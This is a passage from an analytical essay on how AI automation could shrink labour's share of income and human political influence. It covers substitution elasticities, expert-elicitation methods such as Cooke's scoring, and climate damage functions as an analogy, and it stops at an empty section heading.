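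Comparing industries can still miss the most important mechanism, which is the government's dependence on taxes from wages across the whole country. When a single port is fully automated, its dockers may lose their jobs but keep their political protection, because the government is still funded largely by taxes on other people's wages. The link between economic and political influence could therefore look weak in every automated industry and become strong only when most of the country's work is automated.

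## Estimating how easily AI replaces human labour

The couplings describe how an initial loss of influence spreads between domains. In the economy, the size of this initial loss, the direct pressure p_E, depends largely on how easily firms can use AI in place of workers. Economists measure this with the **elasticity of substitution**, σ, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that follows a one percent change in their relative price.

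If σ is 2 and AI becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to workers, firms use 2 percent more AI per worker, so their spending on AI rises by about 1 percent relative to their spending on wages. If σ is 0.5, they use only half a percent more AI per worker, so workers' share of the spending rises. The dividing line is σ = 1, the value in Chen's stress test, where the shares stay the same.

### From more AI to a smaller labour share

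The usual way to build σ into a model is the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [b·K^ρ + (1 − b)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, K is AI capital, L is labour, and b sets the relative importance of capital. At σ = 1, the function becomes K^b·L^(1−b). Suppose firms pay each input its marginal product, the amount that one more unit would add to output. A unit of capital then earns b·(Y/K)^(1/σ), and a worker earns (1 − b)·(Y/L)^(1/σ). Multiplying these by K and L and dividing one by the other gives

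capital income / labour income = (b/(1 − b))·(K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Labour's share of all income is 1/(1 + r), where r is the ratio of capital income to labour income. If labour starts with 60 percent, r is 2/3. When σ, the elasticity of substitution between AI capital and labour, is 2, a tenfold rise in AI capital per worker multiplies r by the square root of 10. This raises r to 2.11 and cuts labour's share to 32 percent.

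| σ | Labour share after a tenfold rise | Labour share after a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 73% | 83% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 1.25 | 49% | 37% |
| 2 | 32% | 13% |

An analyst needs a measure of economic influence to calculate direct pressure from the table. Suppose, for illustration, that y_E is the proportional fall in the labour share. After a tenfold rise, p_E is 19 percent at σ = 1.25 and 46 percent at σ = 2. At σ = 0.8 it is negative, because more AI would increase workers' economic influence. If all six links have a strength of 0.3 and AI puts direct pressure only on the economy, political influence eventually falls by 11 percent at σ = 1.25 and 27 percent at σ = 2.

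The loop gain L is 0.32 in both cases because σ changes the pressure but not the links. An economist who knew σ exactly still couldn't tell from it whether the feedback sustains itself. But in the version of the model with a tipping point, a high σ could raise the pressure enough to tip a society into the high-loss state.

The table also treats all capital as AI and gives it 40 percent of income from the start. If AI began with 2 percent and labour with the other 98, a hundredfold rise in AI at σ = 2 would still leave labour with 83 percent, and a second hundredfold rise would leave it with 33 percent. A small starting share for AI delays the fall in labour's share, so the early years could look harmless even if σ is quite high.

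### Three relationships with the same symbol

The σ in the table measures substitution between capital and labour across a whole economy. Other models use the same letter for substitution between tasks, or between computing power and researchers at AI companies, so the three kinds of estimate aren't interchangeable.

A task elasticity measures how well more of one kind of work makes up for a shortage of another. It is low if, say, extra software can't make up for a lack of electricians. It doesn't measure how well a machine can do an electrician's job. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, sets the elasticity between research tasks at 0.61, but treats AI and people as perfect substitutes within any task that AI can do. If each input earns its marginal product, the split of income in this model is

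AI income / labour income = (a/(1 − a))^(1/σ)·(X/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where a is the share of tasks that AI can do and X is the amount of AI labour, measured in worker-equivalents. If a is fixed, more AI labour raises the human share of income whenever σ is below 1, as in the first table. But a won't stay fixed if AI keeps improving.

Suppose AI can do 40 percent of tasks and people earn 60 percent of income. Then AI labour grows tenfold, with σ at 0.61 throughout. The result depends on how many tasks AI can do by then:

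| Share of tasks AI can do after the rise | Labour share |
|---|---|
| 40% | 87% |
| 62% | 60% |
| 80% | 26% |

All the rows use an elasticity of 0.61, but the ordinary capital–labour formula gives only the first. Someone who used that formula alone would conclude that AI strengthens workers.

Published models often use estimates of one relationship to set the value for another. According to Tadepalli, models of AI-driven growth use a task elasticity between 0.5 and 0.67, based on economy-wide estimates for capital and labour. Tadepalli's own value of 0.61 comes from one of these models, GATE, which the research group Epoch AI built.

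*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cautions that the economy-wide elasticity of substitution may differ a lot from the one inside firms, and that the economy-wide estimate uses a measure of capital that combines too many kinds of equipment to be informative about AI. The review also objects to treating substitution as a fixed property of the technology, because it depends partly on how firms organise work. A hospital could buy the same diagnostic software to replace radiologists or to check their work, and the measured elasticity would differ.

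### What researchers have estimated

The standard method follows from the marginal products above. If w is the wage and q is the price of using a unit of capital, then

ln(K/L) = constant + σ·ln(w/q)

so a researcher can regress the logarithm of capital per worker on the logarithm of the relative price, and the slope is an estimate of σ. The difficulty is that wages and prices don't move by themselves. A new technology can make firms want more capital and raise wages at the same time, which would look like substitution.

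For decades, economists have estimated how easily capital replaces labour, measured by the elasticity of substitution. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Wabenga Yango, 2026) summarises some of the results. Chirinko's 2008 survey centres on 0.4 to 0.6, and Oberfield and Raval's 2021 estimates are between 0.5 and 0.7. Karabarbounis and Neiman, who used a high elasticity to explain the falling labour share, reached only about 1.3. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 3,186 estimates in a meta-analysis, *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*. The average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 after they corrected for publication bias and two problems of method.

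If these values applied to AI, using more AI would raise labour's share of income. But they mostly describe buildings, vehicles and machines that need people to run them, and AI might change that need.

More recently, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated how easily researchers' labour can substitute for computing power in AI research, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This affects how fast AI could improve if it took over the researchers' work, and therefore how fast AI capital might grow. The simple regression gives σ = 2.58, so labour and compute look like good substitutes.

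Whitfill and Wu then considered that AI research may need experiments close to the size of the largest current models. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but the models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. When they adjusted for this by adding training compute to the regression, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

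The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company could run, so experiments per researcher vary only with the number of staff. They acknowledge that this version could be badly wrong.

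The simple version also has a weakness, because its estimate drops from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. They describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the dividing line of 1. With a standard error of about 0.1, however, the true value could still be 1.

*When AI Levels the Playing Field* (Chen and Meng, 2026) reports an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 1.17, with a standard error of 1.64. Chen and Meng estimated it by adjusting five parameters of a model until its output came close to six published figures, such as how much AI narrows the gap between strong and weak workers. They didn't observe firms substituting one task for another. The estimate depends almost entirely on one of the six figures, a fall of 2.5 percentage points in the extra pay that education brings in routine mental work, and that figure is uncertain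 by 40 percent.

The model reproduces all six figures closely and passes a formal test of fit, but a wide range of values for σ would fit almost as well. The 95 percent interval for σ runs from 0.25 to 5.0, and the upper end is so round that it may be the limit of Chen and Meng's search. Putting this interval into the capital–labour formula would give a labour share anywhere between 19 and 99.9 percent after a tenfold rise in AI capital, but σ here is a task elasticity and doesn't belong in that formula. Chen and Meng say that the data identify σ poorly, and they treat their prediction that the returns to some kinds of education will fall as conditional on σ being above 1.

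With a range this wide, an analyst should run the model at each value of σ and, if an average is needed, average the results rather than the values of σ. Suppose the analyst considers σ = 0.8 and σ = 2 equally likely. After a hundredfold rise in AI capital, the labour share is 83 percent in the first case and 13 percent in the second, an average of 48 percent. Running the model once at the average σ of 1.4 gives 29 percent.

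### A smaller share and a higher wage

Wages can rise even when labour's share of output falls. In the two-input model, with σ = 2 and a hundredfold rise in AI capital, output per worker grows to 21 times its old level. Labour's share falls from 60 to 13 percent, but the wage is 4.6 times as high as before.

In fact, more capital can never lower the wage in that model. It can once a third input is present, as in Wabenga Yango's model of an ageing society, which separates AI from physical capital such as buildings and ordinary machines. AI and workers compete for the use of the physical capital. If its amount and the number of hours worked stay fixed, a 1 percent rise in AI capital changes the wage by

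(1 − α)·s − ρ·s percent

where α is the share of income that goes to physical capital (0.33), and s is AI's share of the income it splits with labour (0.206). The term (1 − α)·s is the gain from higher productivity, and ρ·s is the loss from displacement. They are equal when σ is 1/α, or about 3.03. Above that value, AI lowers the marginal product of labour and therefore the wage. The labour share falls as soon as σ is above 1, so anywhere between 1 and 3.03 wages rise while labour's share shrinks.

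Wabenga Yango sets σ at 2. At that value, a 10 percent increase in AI capital raises output by 1.38 percent and the wage by 0.35 percent, while the labour share falls by about 1 percent. The paper calls this choice conservative because 2 is higher than most estimates, and says wages would fall only at values outside the empirical range. However, those estimates are the capital–labour values above, and the paper notes that direct estimates for AI and labour are scarce. The value of σ at which wages start to fall also depends on α, and would be 2.5 if physical capital earned 40 percent of income.

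Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026), in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, call the elasticity of substitution (σ) between AI and formal labour "pivotal" in their model of a Latin American economy, where about half of all workers have informal jobs without legal protection. When they lower the price of imported AI by 1 percent, formal firms cut jobs at σ = 1.5 and the workers move into informal ones, while at σ = 0.8 formal employment grows. The real wage rises in both cases. They point out that Oberfield and Raval's estimates don't cover AI and that no direct estimates exist for Latin America, so they infer a range of 0.8 to 1.6 from studies of which occupations AI could affect.

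The elasticity σ may matter less than they suggest. Their formal firms have essentially the same production function as Wabenga Yango's, with α at 0.4, so AI lowers labour's marginal product only when σ is above 2.5. At σ = 1.5, cheaper AI should make formal firms want more workers if the wage and the stock of physical capital stay the same. The job losses probably occur because higher incomes increase demand for informal services, which pushes up wages and draws workers out of formal firms. That depends on what people buy as well as on σ.

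Wages' share of national income usually matters more for human influence than the level of wages. A worker whose wage has risen 4.6-fold may live much better, but if wages make up only 13 percent of national income, the government no longer depends much on taxing wages. Higher wages could still help people fund campaigns and strikes, which would count as balancing feedback.

### Bottlenecks and full automation

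The strongest reason to expect labour to keep its value is that a shortage of one kind of work can hold back the rest of production. This happens in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) because the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1. Jones and Tonetti find that in past US growth, capital's productivity within tasks has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour's. Automation therefore raises output mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. The tasks that people still do then limit how much the economy can produce.

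Tasks that AI can't do can severely limit how much it raises output. Suppose the elasticity between tasks is 0.5 and AI makes some tasks unlimited and free. If those tasks used to earn 2 percent of all income, output rises by only 2 percent. If they earned half, output doubles, and if they earned 99 percent, it grows a hundredfold. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) similarly concludes that growth speeds up greatly only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. In the calculation, all income eventually goes to the tasks that remain scarce. If only people can do them, labour's share rises towards 100 percent, and the direct pressure on the economy is negative.

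Critics mostly dispute how long this would last. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, but expects at least 30 percent because it expects automation to come sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between the two camps to how seriously they take bottlenecks, and cites a much slower projection from the same paper, in which output is only 4 percent higher by 2040. Better estimates of σ between tasks wouldn't resolve the dispute, because both sides could accept the same σ and still disagree this much over how fast the share of tasks that AI can do will grow.

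In Tadepalli's model, the old elasticity stops applying even before AI can do every task. As AI learns more tasks, a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more of them, until it is worth having people help with tasks that AI can also do. This happens when a, the share of tasks AI can do, reaches X/(L + X), where X is AI labour and L is human labour. If there is nine times as much AI labour as human labour, it happens at 90 percent of tasks. From then on, total output is proportional to X + L, so an extra worker and the equivalent amount of AI are perfect substitutes, and the effective elasticity between them jumps from 0.61 to infinity. The labour share in this example is then 10 percent, and it falls to 1 percent if AI labour grows to 99 times human labour and can do at least 99 percent of tasks.

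Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar result for an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. Output becomes a linear function of computing power and labour, wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of income goes to zero. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, are more pessimistic about wages. In their model, wages can rise forever if there are always enough harder tasks left for people, but they collapse if machines can eventually do every task people can.

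Full automation in this sense doesn't require everyone to lose their job. Restrepo calls the work that growth depends on "bottleneck" work and the rest "supplementary". All bottleneck work is automated, but people may keep doing some supplementary work. Fortune (2026) reports that Restrepo thinks this may include much of what people do today, because it isn't important enough to justify the computing power.

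The survival of human jobs isn't good evidence that people remain a weak link. A country could have full employment and stable wages while its workers' share of income approached zero and they lost most of the leverage they get from being needed. So besides checking employment figures, an analyst estimating p_E would have to ask what would stop functioning if the workers stopped working.

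## Asking experts for the missing numbers

Past cases don't show how strong three of the six links are, and few of those cases involved AI. An analyst who still wants to run the model can ask people who study economies, governments and the media how strong they expect the links to be. In *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) call this structured elicitation only if it follows a protocol written in advance and produces probability distributions.

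The analyst should ask experts about quantities that someone could later look up. Asking "How strong is g_PE?" won't work because nobody has ever observed a coupling, and two experts who agree about the world could give different numbers because they imagine different units. For each quantity, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile, which are the values that the truth has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below. Experts also write down their reasons, which can show whether two people understood the question in the same way. The analyst then combines the answers and converts them to couplings.

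### A question about how the economy affects politics

Here is a possible question for the link from the economy to politics:

> Suppose automation lowers labour's share of US national income from 55 to 45 percent by 2035, and the share then stays there. Between 2045 and 2049, Congress will settle some questions on which most wage earners want one outcome and most of the wealthiest tenth of households want another. On what percentage of these questions will the wage earners get their way? Give your 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Then answer again, supposing that labour's share stays at 55 percent.

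The question starts from the labour share so that opinions about how fast AI will improve don't affect the answers. In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues similarly asked 22 experts how much the ice sheets would add to sea level if the world warmed by 2°C or 5°C. Asking about emissions instead would have mixed in the experts' views on climate sensitivity.

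The second version of the question provides a baseline, and the ten-year wait allows time for politics to react. With a recovery rate of 0.2 a year, 45 percent of the eventual political response has occurred after three years and 86 percent after ten, or less if culture reacts too. The measure still misses some effects, such as wage earners losing influence over which questions Congress takes up.

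Suppose an expert's medians are 40 percent with the higher labour share and 35 percent with the lower one. In proportional terms, an economic loss of 18 percent then goes with a political loss of 12.5 percent, a ratio R of 0.69. If R were the coupling g itself, it would be well above the critical value of 0.5 and imply a runaway. But the expert was probably imagining a whole society, in which a lower labour share also changes culture and culture changes politics. If all the links are equal and the response is complete, R = g/(1 − g), so g = R/(1 + R), or 0.41, which implies a stable society.

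A full conversion must preserve the whole distribution, for instance by searching for the couplings whose predictions reproduce the experts' percentiles. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments* does this for a model of the Antarctic ice sheet. Its projections, especially the extreme ones, depended considerably on the shape of the curve the modellers drew through the experts' answers. Three percentiles don't determine the tails of a distribution, so the analyst should try more than one shape.

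### Three ways to combine the answers

Under the Sheffield framework (SHELF), each expert first answers alone. With a facilitator, the group then discusses the differences and agrees on one probability distribution. If the experts can't agree, they consider how a rational impartial observer would describe the group's views.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) also begins with individual answers and a discussion, but each expert then gives a second estimate and the analyst combines these mathematically. In Cooke's classical model, which doesn't require discussion, the analyst tests the experts on questions with known answers and gives more weight to those who do well.

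The IDEA protocol seems the best starting point for estimating the couplings. Economists, political scientists and media researchers will need to talk, at least to learn what the others mean by "influence", but forcing them to agree could hide the disagreement that matters most. The analyst can still use Cooke's weights to combine their estimates in the last step.

### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

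Cooke's method scores experts on **calibration** and **informativeness** (here, calibration means how well their stated probabilities match what happens). If an expert's percentiles are right, 5 percent of the true answers should fall below the 5th percentile, 45 percent between the 5th and the 50th, 45 percent between the 50th and the 95th, and 5 percent above the 95th. The analyst compares these expected shares, p_k, with the observed shares, s_k, over n test questions, known as seed questions:

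2n·Σ_k s_k·ln(s_k/p_k)

The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a value at least this large by chance. These are the scores of three imaginary experts on 16 seed questions:

| Expert | Below 5th | 5th–50th | 50th–95th | Above 95th | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 0.99 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0.40 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.001 |

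Expert C is badly overconfident, since half of the true answers fall outside a range that should contain 90 percent of them.

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the second score rewards narrow ones. For each seed question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's answer and the truth, and extends it a little. The informativeness score is Σ_k p_k·ln(p_k/r_k), averaged over the questions, where r_k is the fraction of this extended range that each of the expert's four intervals takes up. If the extended range runs from 0 to 1, an expert who puts the three percentiles at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 scores 1.15, while one who puts them at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 scores 0.13.

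Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and informativeness scores, and experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. If C always gives the narrow answer and A the wide one, A still gets 99 percent of the weight. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* (Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke, 2024) explains that informativeness varies much less between experts than calibration does, so calibration largely decides the weights.

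It is less clear how much the weighting helps. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases, but notes that performance was measured by the same product of scores that sets the weights. Kurowicka and Cooke's group maintains that the advantage also holds on questions not used to set the weights, but *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites studies in which equal weights did about as well or only slightly worse. An analyst can easily report results under both Cooke's weights and equal weights.

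The score also assumes that the seed questions are independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) offers a correction for when they aren't. Sixteen questions about the same recession might contain only as much information as eight independent ones. Scoring C on eight questions instead of sixteen, with the same proportions of hits and misses, raises C's calibration score from 0.001 to 0.04 and C's share of the weight from about 1 percent to 27 percent.

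### Seed questions when the target has no precedent

Nobody can test an expert on past cases of full automation. Bamber and colleagues had a similar problem, because satellites had observed the ice sheets for only about 25 years and no one had observed them in a world 5°C warmer. Their seed questions came from the experts' own field and had answers the researchers could look up. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) tested its experts on past changes in food prices before asking about future prices under different kinds of Brexit.

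For the couplings, the best seed questions would ask how one domain changed after a shock to another, as the target questions do. An analyst could ask how much turnout changed in a particular district over the two elections after its largest factory closed. Questions about statistics due for publication in a few months would also work, and no expert could have read the answers.

Such questions test whether people know the limits of their knowledge, but not whether they would still know them if society changed without precedent. An expert who has learned from decades of ordinary politics how far turnout usually moves might be confidently wrong about a society that no longer needs workers. A bad score is still a good reason to distrust someone's range for g, but a good one is only weak evidence that the range is reliable.

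Weighting the experts doesn't produce agreement either. In the ice-sheet study, only eight of the 22 experts received any weight, and two of them held more than half of the total weight. With 5°C of warming by 2100, one of the two expected the ice sheets to add 789 millimetres to sea level on average, and the other expected 431.

### Why the links between the answers matter

Suppose, for illustration, that the experts think each of the six couplings is equally likely to take any value between 0.2 and 0.6. If all six always have the same value, feedback sustains itself whenever that value is above 0.5, which has a probability of 25 percent.

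Suppose instead that the values of the six links are independent. A simulation draws a value for each link at random from the range, calculates the loop gain L, and repeats this many times. L reaches 1 in about 1.4 percent of draws, because high values for some links are usually offset by lower values for others. An analyst who asked experts only for the six ranges couldn't tell whether the risk was one in four or one in seventy.

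Assuming the six couplings are independent affects the result, because they all depend on the same recovery rate. If society recovers a fifth more slowly than expected, all six are 25 percent higher.

To measure dependence, Bamber and colleagues asked their experts directly how likely one process is to be above its median if another is above its own. For unrelated processes the answer is 50 percent. They then asked the same about the 95th percentiles, where the answer would be 5 percent. The second question matters because two quantities can be almost unrelated in ordinary conditions and still reach extremes together, which the usual bell-curve model of dependence rules out. When Kurowicka and colleagues included the experts' answers, the estimated chance that the ice sheets would add more than two metres to sea level by 2100 with 5°C of warming rose from 1 percent to 4.8 percent.

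Six couplings form 15 pairs, so this method would need 30 extra questions. The answers may also contradict each other. For example, one ice expert's judgments about three processes in Greenland didn't fit together in any distribution the researchers tried. It may be easier to ask about the recovery rate and the spillovers separately and calculate the couplings from them, though the spillovers could depend on each other too.

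The analyst also has to keep each expert's answers together. Suppose one expert thinks that all six links are 0.3, another thinks that all are 0.55, and both get equal weight. The chance of a runaway is then 50 percent, because only the second expert's values make the system unstable. If the analyst instead pools the answers for each link and draws each link separately, most draws mix the two experts' values, and the chance falls to 11 percent.

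### What experts have forecast about AI

The closest existing survey to what the model needs is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, several of whom work at the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with a record of high accuracy ("superforecasters") and 401 members of the public for forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Economists on average gave a 14 percent chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

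| Economists' median forecast for 2050 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of output (55.5% in 2025) | 52% | 50% | 45% |

The AI experts' median for the rapid scenario was 40 percent. Economists expected annual growth of 3.5 percent in that scenario, far below the figure of about 30 percent that some writers have discussed.

A fall from 55.5 to 45 percent is a proportional loss of 19 percent. This figure is closer to the final loss y_E than to the direct pressure p_E, because the economists were forecasting what would happen after any reaction from politics and culture. If all links are 0.3 and every domain faces the same pressure, a final loss of 19 percent implies a direct pressure of about 7.6 percent. Entering 19 percent as the pressure would count the feedback twice and produce a loss of 47 percent.

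Karger and colleagues also broke down the total variance in economists' forecasts of growth in 2030. Disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI accounts for 16 percent, and disagreement about how fast AI will progress for only 0.3 percent. Most of the rest is each forecaster's own uncertainty. This suggests that conditional questions are the ones worth asking when eliciting couplings. The two kinds of disagreement aren't perfectly separated, since two people may imagine different technologies when they read "rapid".

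The survey doesn't provide any of the six couplings. It comes closest on the link from politics to the economy, because economists forecast the effects of specific policies. The median economist expected a retraining programme to raise labour force participation by half a percentage point by 2030. But to estimate the coupling, we would also need to know how much less likely such a programme becomes when people lose political influence.

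The forecasts themselves may be unreliable. Only about 3 percent of the experts whom Karger and colleagues invited completed the survey, and the researchers suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to the historical data shown on the screen. The Forecasting Research Institute has separately warned, based on recent benchmark scores, that its typical expert expects too little AI progress. In February 2026, members of the institute's long-running expert panel gave rapid progress a higher probability than this survey's respondents did, but made nearly the same economic forecasts. Experts can therefore update their views on AI without changing their views on society, and it is hard to tell whether this reflects good judgment or inertia.

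The wording of a question can matter even more. Grace and co-authors surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for the research project AI Impacts. The combined forecast was a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be much closer. An analyst should ask different experts the economy-to-politics question in at least two wordings, and treat any gap between the answers as part of the uncertainty in g.

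### Language models as substitute experts

Expert panels are slow and expensive, while a language model can answer hundreds of questions in a day. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) had one model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play five experts on Germany's energy transition. The simulated experts chose 15 factors, such as public acceptance and policy stringency, and defined three states for each. They then debated and scored, from −3 to +3, how strongly each state of one factor supports or hinders each state of another, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A simulation turned the scores into 10,000 possible paths to 2050.

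Estimating the six couplings requires this kind of table, and Ross and Ross published the full debate of more than 250,000 words. But the study has not been peer-reviewed, and it reports no comparison with human experts and no test on seed questions. It shows that a model can fill in the table, but not whether the numbers are any good.

Five roles played by one model also shouldn't be counted as five independent opinions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9 (an illustrative figure), averaging their answers gives only as much information as 1.1 independent experts. Ross and Ross mention using several different models as a possible extension. Their stress test has a related weakness. It adds an independent random error to each score, so it won't reveal whether the model overestimates how strongly all the factors support one another.

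A model's estimates could be weighted by its score on Cooke's test, as the experts' are, if the answers to the seed questions came out after its training ended. Until a model has been tested this way, it is more useful for drafting questions and suggesting mechanisms that the human panel might have missed.

### Does elicitation make ignorance look precise?

A distribution for g with a median of 0.41 looks like a measurement, even if the experts were mostly guessing. Readers may forget that it came from expert judgment, and later modelers may copy the median without the range.

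Kurowicka and colleagues reply that risk analysts have always worked with too little data and untested models, and that calling this "deep uncertainty" can become an excuse for going back to unstructured opinion. They argue that a probability distribution describes the experts' own uncertainty, not a true distribution that the experts fail to know. A good procedure can record and test that uncertainty.

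The reply is convincing for anyone who runs the model. A modeller who leaves out the link from culture to the economy has set it to zero, and one who copies 0.3 from an earlier paper has accepted the judgment behind it. Both are still relying on expert opinion, but it is one person's opinion, without a range or a written reason. Elicitation doesn't have to narrow the range. Bamber and colleagues found that expert uncertainty had grown since a similar exercise several years earlier.

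No one has to accept the probabilities that an analyst elicits from experts. A government and its critics could each elicit careful probability distributions from experts they trust and still disagree about the chance of a runaway. They would then need a way to choose policies without agreed probabilities. An analyst can at least make the disagreement visible by publishing each expert's answers next to the combined ones.

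## How climate economists set damages they could not observe

For more than thirty years, climate economists have estimated the economic damage from warming of 4 to 6°C, which no human society has lived through. Governments use these estimates to calculate the social cost of carbon, the damage in dollars from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide.

The numbers come from integrated assessment models, which join a simple model of the climate to a model of the economy. The best known is DICE, which the economist William Nordhaus first developed around 1990. In DICE,

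net output = (1 − Λ)·(1 − Ω)·gross output

where Λ is the share of output that society spends on cutting emissions and Ω is the share it loses to warming. The **damage function** gives Ω for each temperature. DICE then searches for the emission cuts that make people best off over time, so a damage function that stays low at high temperatures leads it to recommend modest cuts.

Economists can't observe Ω at 5°C, because the world has so far warmed by only about 1.5°C. They can't reliably infer it by comparing hot places with cold ones either. Weitzman (2010) points out in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages* that people live well in places 12°C warmer than Yakutsk in Siberia, but that this is weak evidence about the effects of warming the whole planet by 12°C.

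### Where the coefficient in DICE comes from

Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, describe the 2023 version of DICE. They add up three losses at 3°C of warming:

- 1.6 percent of output from a synthesis of published damage studies
- 1 percent from a study of tipping points in the climate
- 0.5 percent as a "judgmental adjustment" for what the studies leave out

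The total is 3.1 percent at 3°C of warming. Barrage and Nordhaus then assume that damage grows with the square of the temperature, so this one estimate determines the whole curve. An earlier version of the paper, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), gives the formula as Ω = 0.003467·T². At 6°C, the loss is four times as large, or 12.5 percent. That figure comes from the assumed formula, not from any study of a world at 6°C.

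They describe the coefficient as almost twice that of the 2016 version. New damage studies raised the first component from 1.2 to 1.6 percent, which explains only a small part of the increase. Most of it comes from the tipping points and the larger allowance for omissions. The published studies generally leave out extreme events, social unrest and biodiversity loss, so setting the allowance at zero would also have been a judgment, and probably a worse one.

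Barrage and Nordhaus put a "warning label" on the formula outside 1 to 4°C. They also run DICE with an alternative loss of 9 percent at 3°C, which raises the social cost of carbon in 2020 from $50 to $124 a tonne. The alternative is also quadratic, so it tests the size of the damage but not the shape of the curve.

### The same past and a different future

Weitzman tested the shape. He started from the quadratic function in an older version of DICE and added a second term:

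D = 1 − 1/(1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754)

The exponent of 6.754 comes from two guesses rather than a measurement. Weitzman supposed that warming of 6°C would leave people with the equivalent of 50 percent of their consumption, and that 12°C would leave them with 1 percent. The denominator must then be 2 at 6°C and 100 at 12°C. After subtracting the 1 and the quadratic term, the new term has to be 0.914 at 6°C and 98.66 at 12°C. It therefore grows 108-fold when the temperature doubles, so the exponent must be 6.754, because 2^6.754 is 108.

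| Warming | Older quadratic | Weitzman | DICE-2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5°C | 1.5% | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 3°C | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.1% |
| 4°C | 3.7% | 8.9% | 5.5% |
| 5°C | 5.6% | 25% | 8.7% |
| 6°C | 7.9% | 50% | 12.5% |

At 1.5°C, the first two functions differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point of output, which is too little for any economic statistics to detect today. DICE-2023 gives more damage than Weitzman's function at 3°C but only a quarter as much at 6°C, so a larger coefficient doesn't resolve the disagreement over the function's shape.

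Weitzman admitted of his own numbers that "All damage functions are made up", especially for extreme situations. His guess about 12°C of warming, which is almost unimaginable, also affects his estimate for 3°C, which people born today may see. Suppose he had assumed that people would keep 5 percent of their consumption at 12°C instead of 1 percent. With the guess for 6°C unchanged, the exponent would fall to about 4.35, and the damage at 3°C would rise from 2.9 to 6.2 percent, even though the new assumption is more optimistic.

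### Estimating damages from the weather

Economists have increasingly estimated damages statistically instead of adding them up by sector. They usually regress economic growth on temperature across many countries and years. In the best-known study of this kind, Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015) found that warmth helps growth in cold countries and harms it in hot ones.

Such a regression relies mainly on unusually warm and cool years, which reflect short-term weather rather than a lasting change in climate. A permanently hotter climate could do less harm per degree, because farmers change crops and people install air conditioning. It could also do more, because a reservoir that lasts through one drought may run dry after ten in a row, and because lasting warming raises the sea level, which a single hot year barely changes. It is hard to tell from the data which effect is larger.

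The forecast also depends on how long the harm lasts. Suppose a degree of warming lowers output by 1 percent. If it does so once, output is still 1 percent lower fifty years later. If it lowers each year's growth by one percentage point, output is about 39 percent lower after fifty years.

In a 2024 working paper, Bilal and Känzig used changes in average global temperature instead of each country's own temperature, and found much larger losses. Their approach can detect harm that affects every country at once. Comparisons between countries miss such harm, just as comparisons between American counties miss any political reaction that all counties share. But they have only a single global temperature series to work with.

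### A retracted estimate

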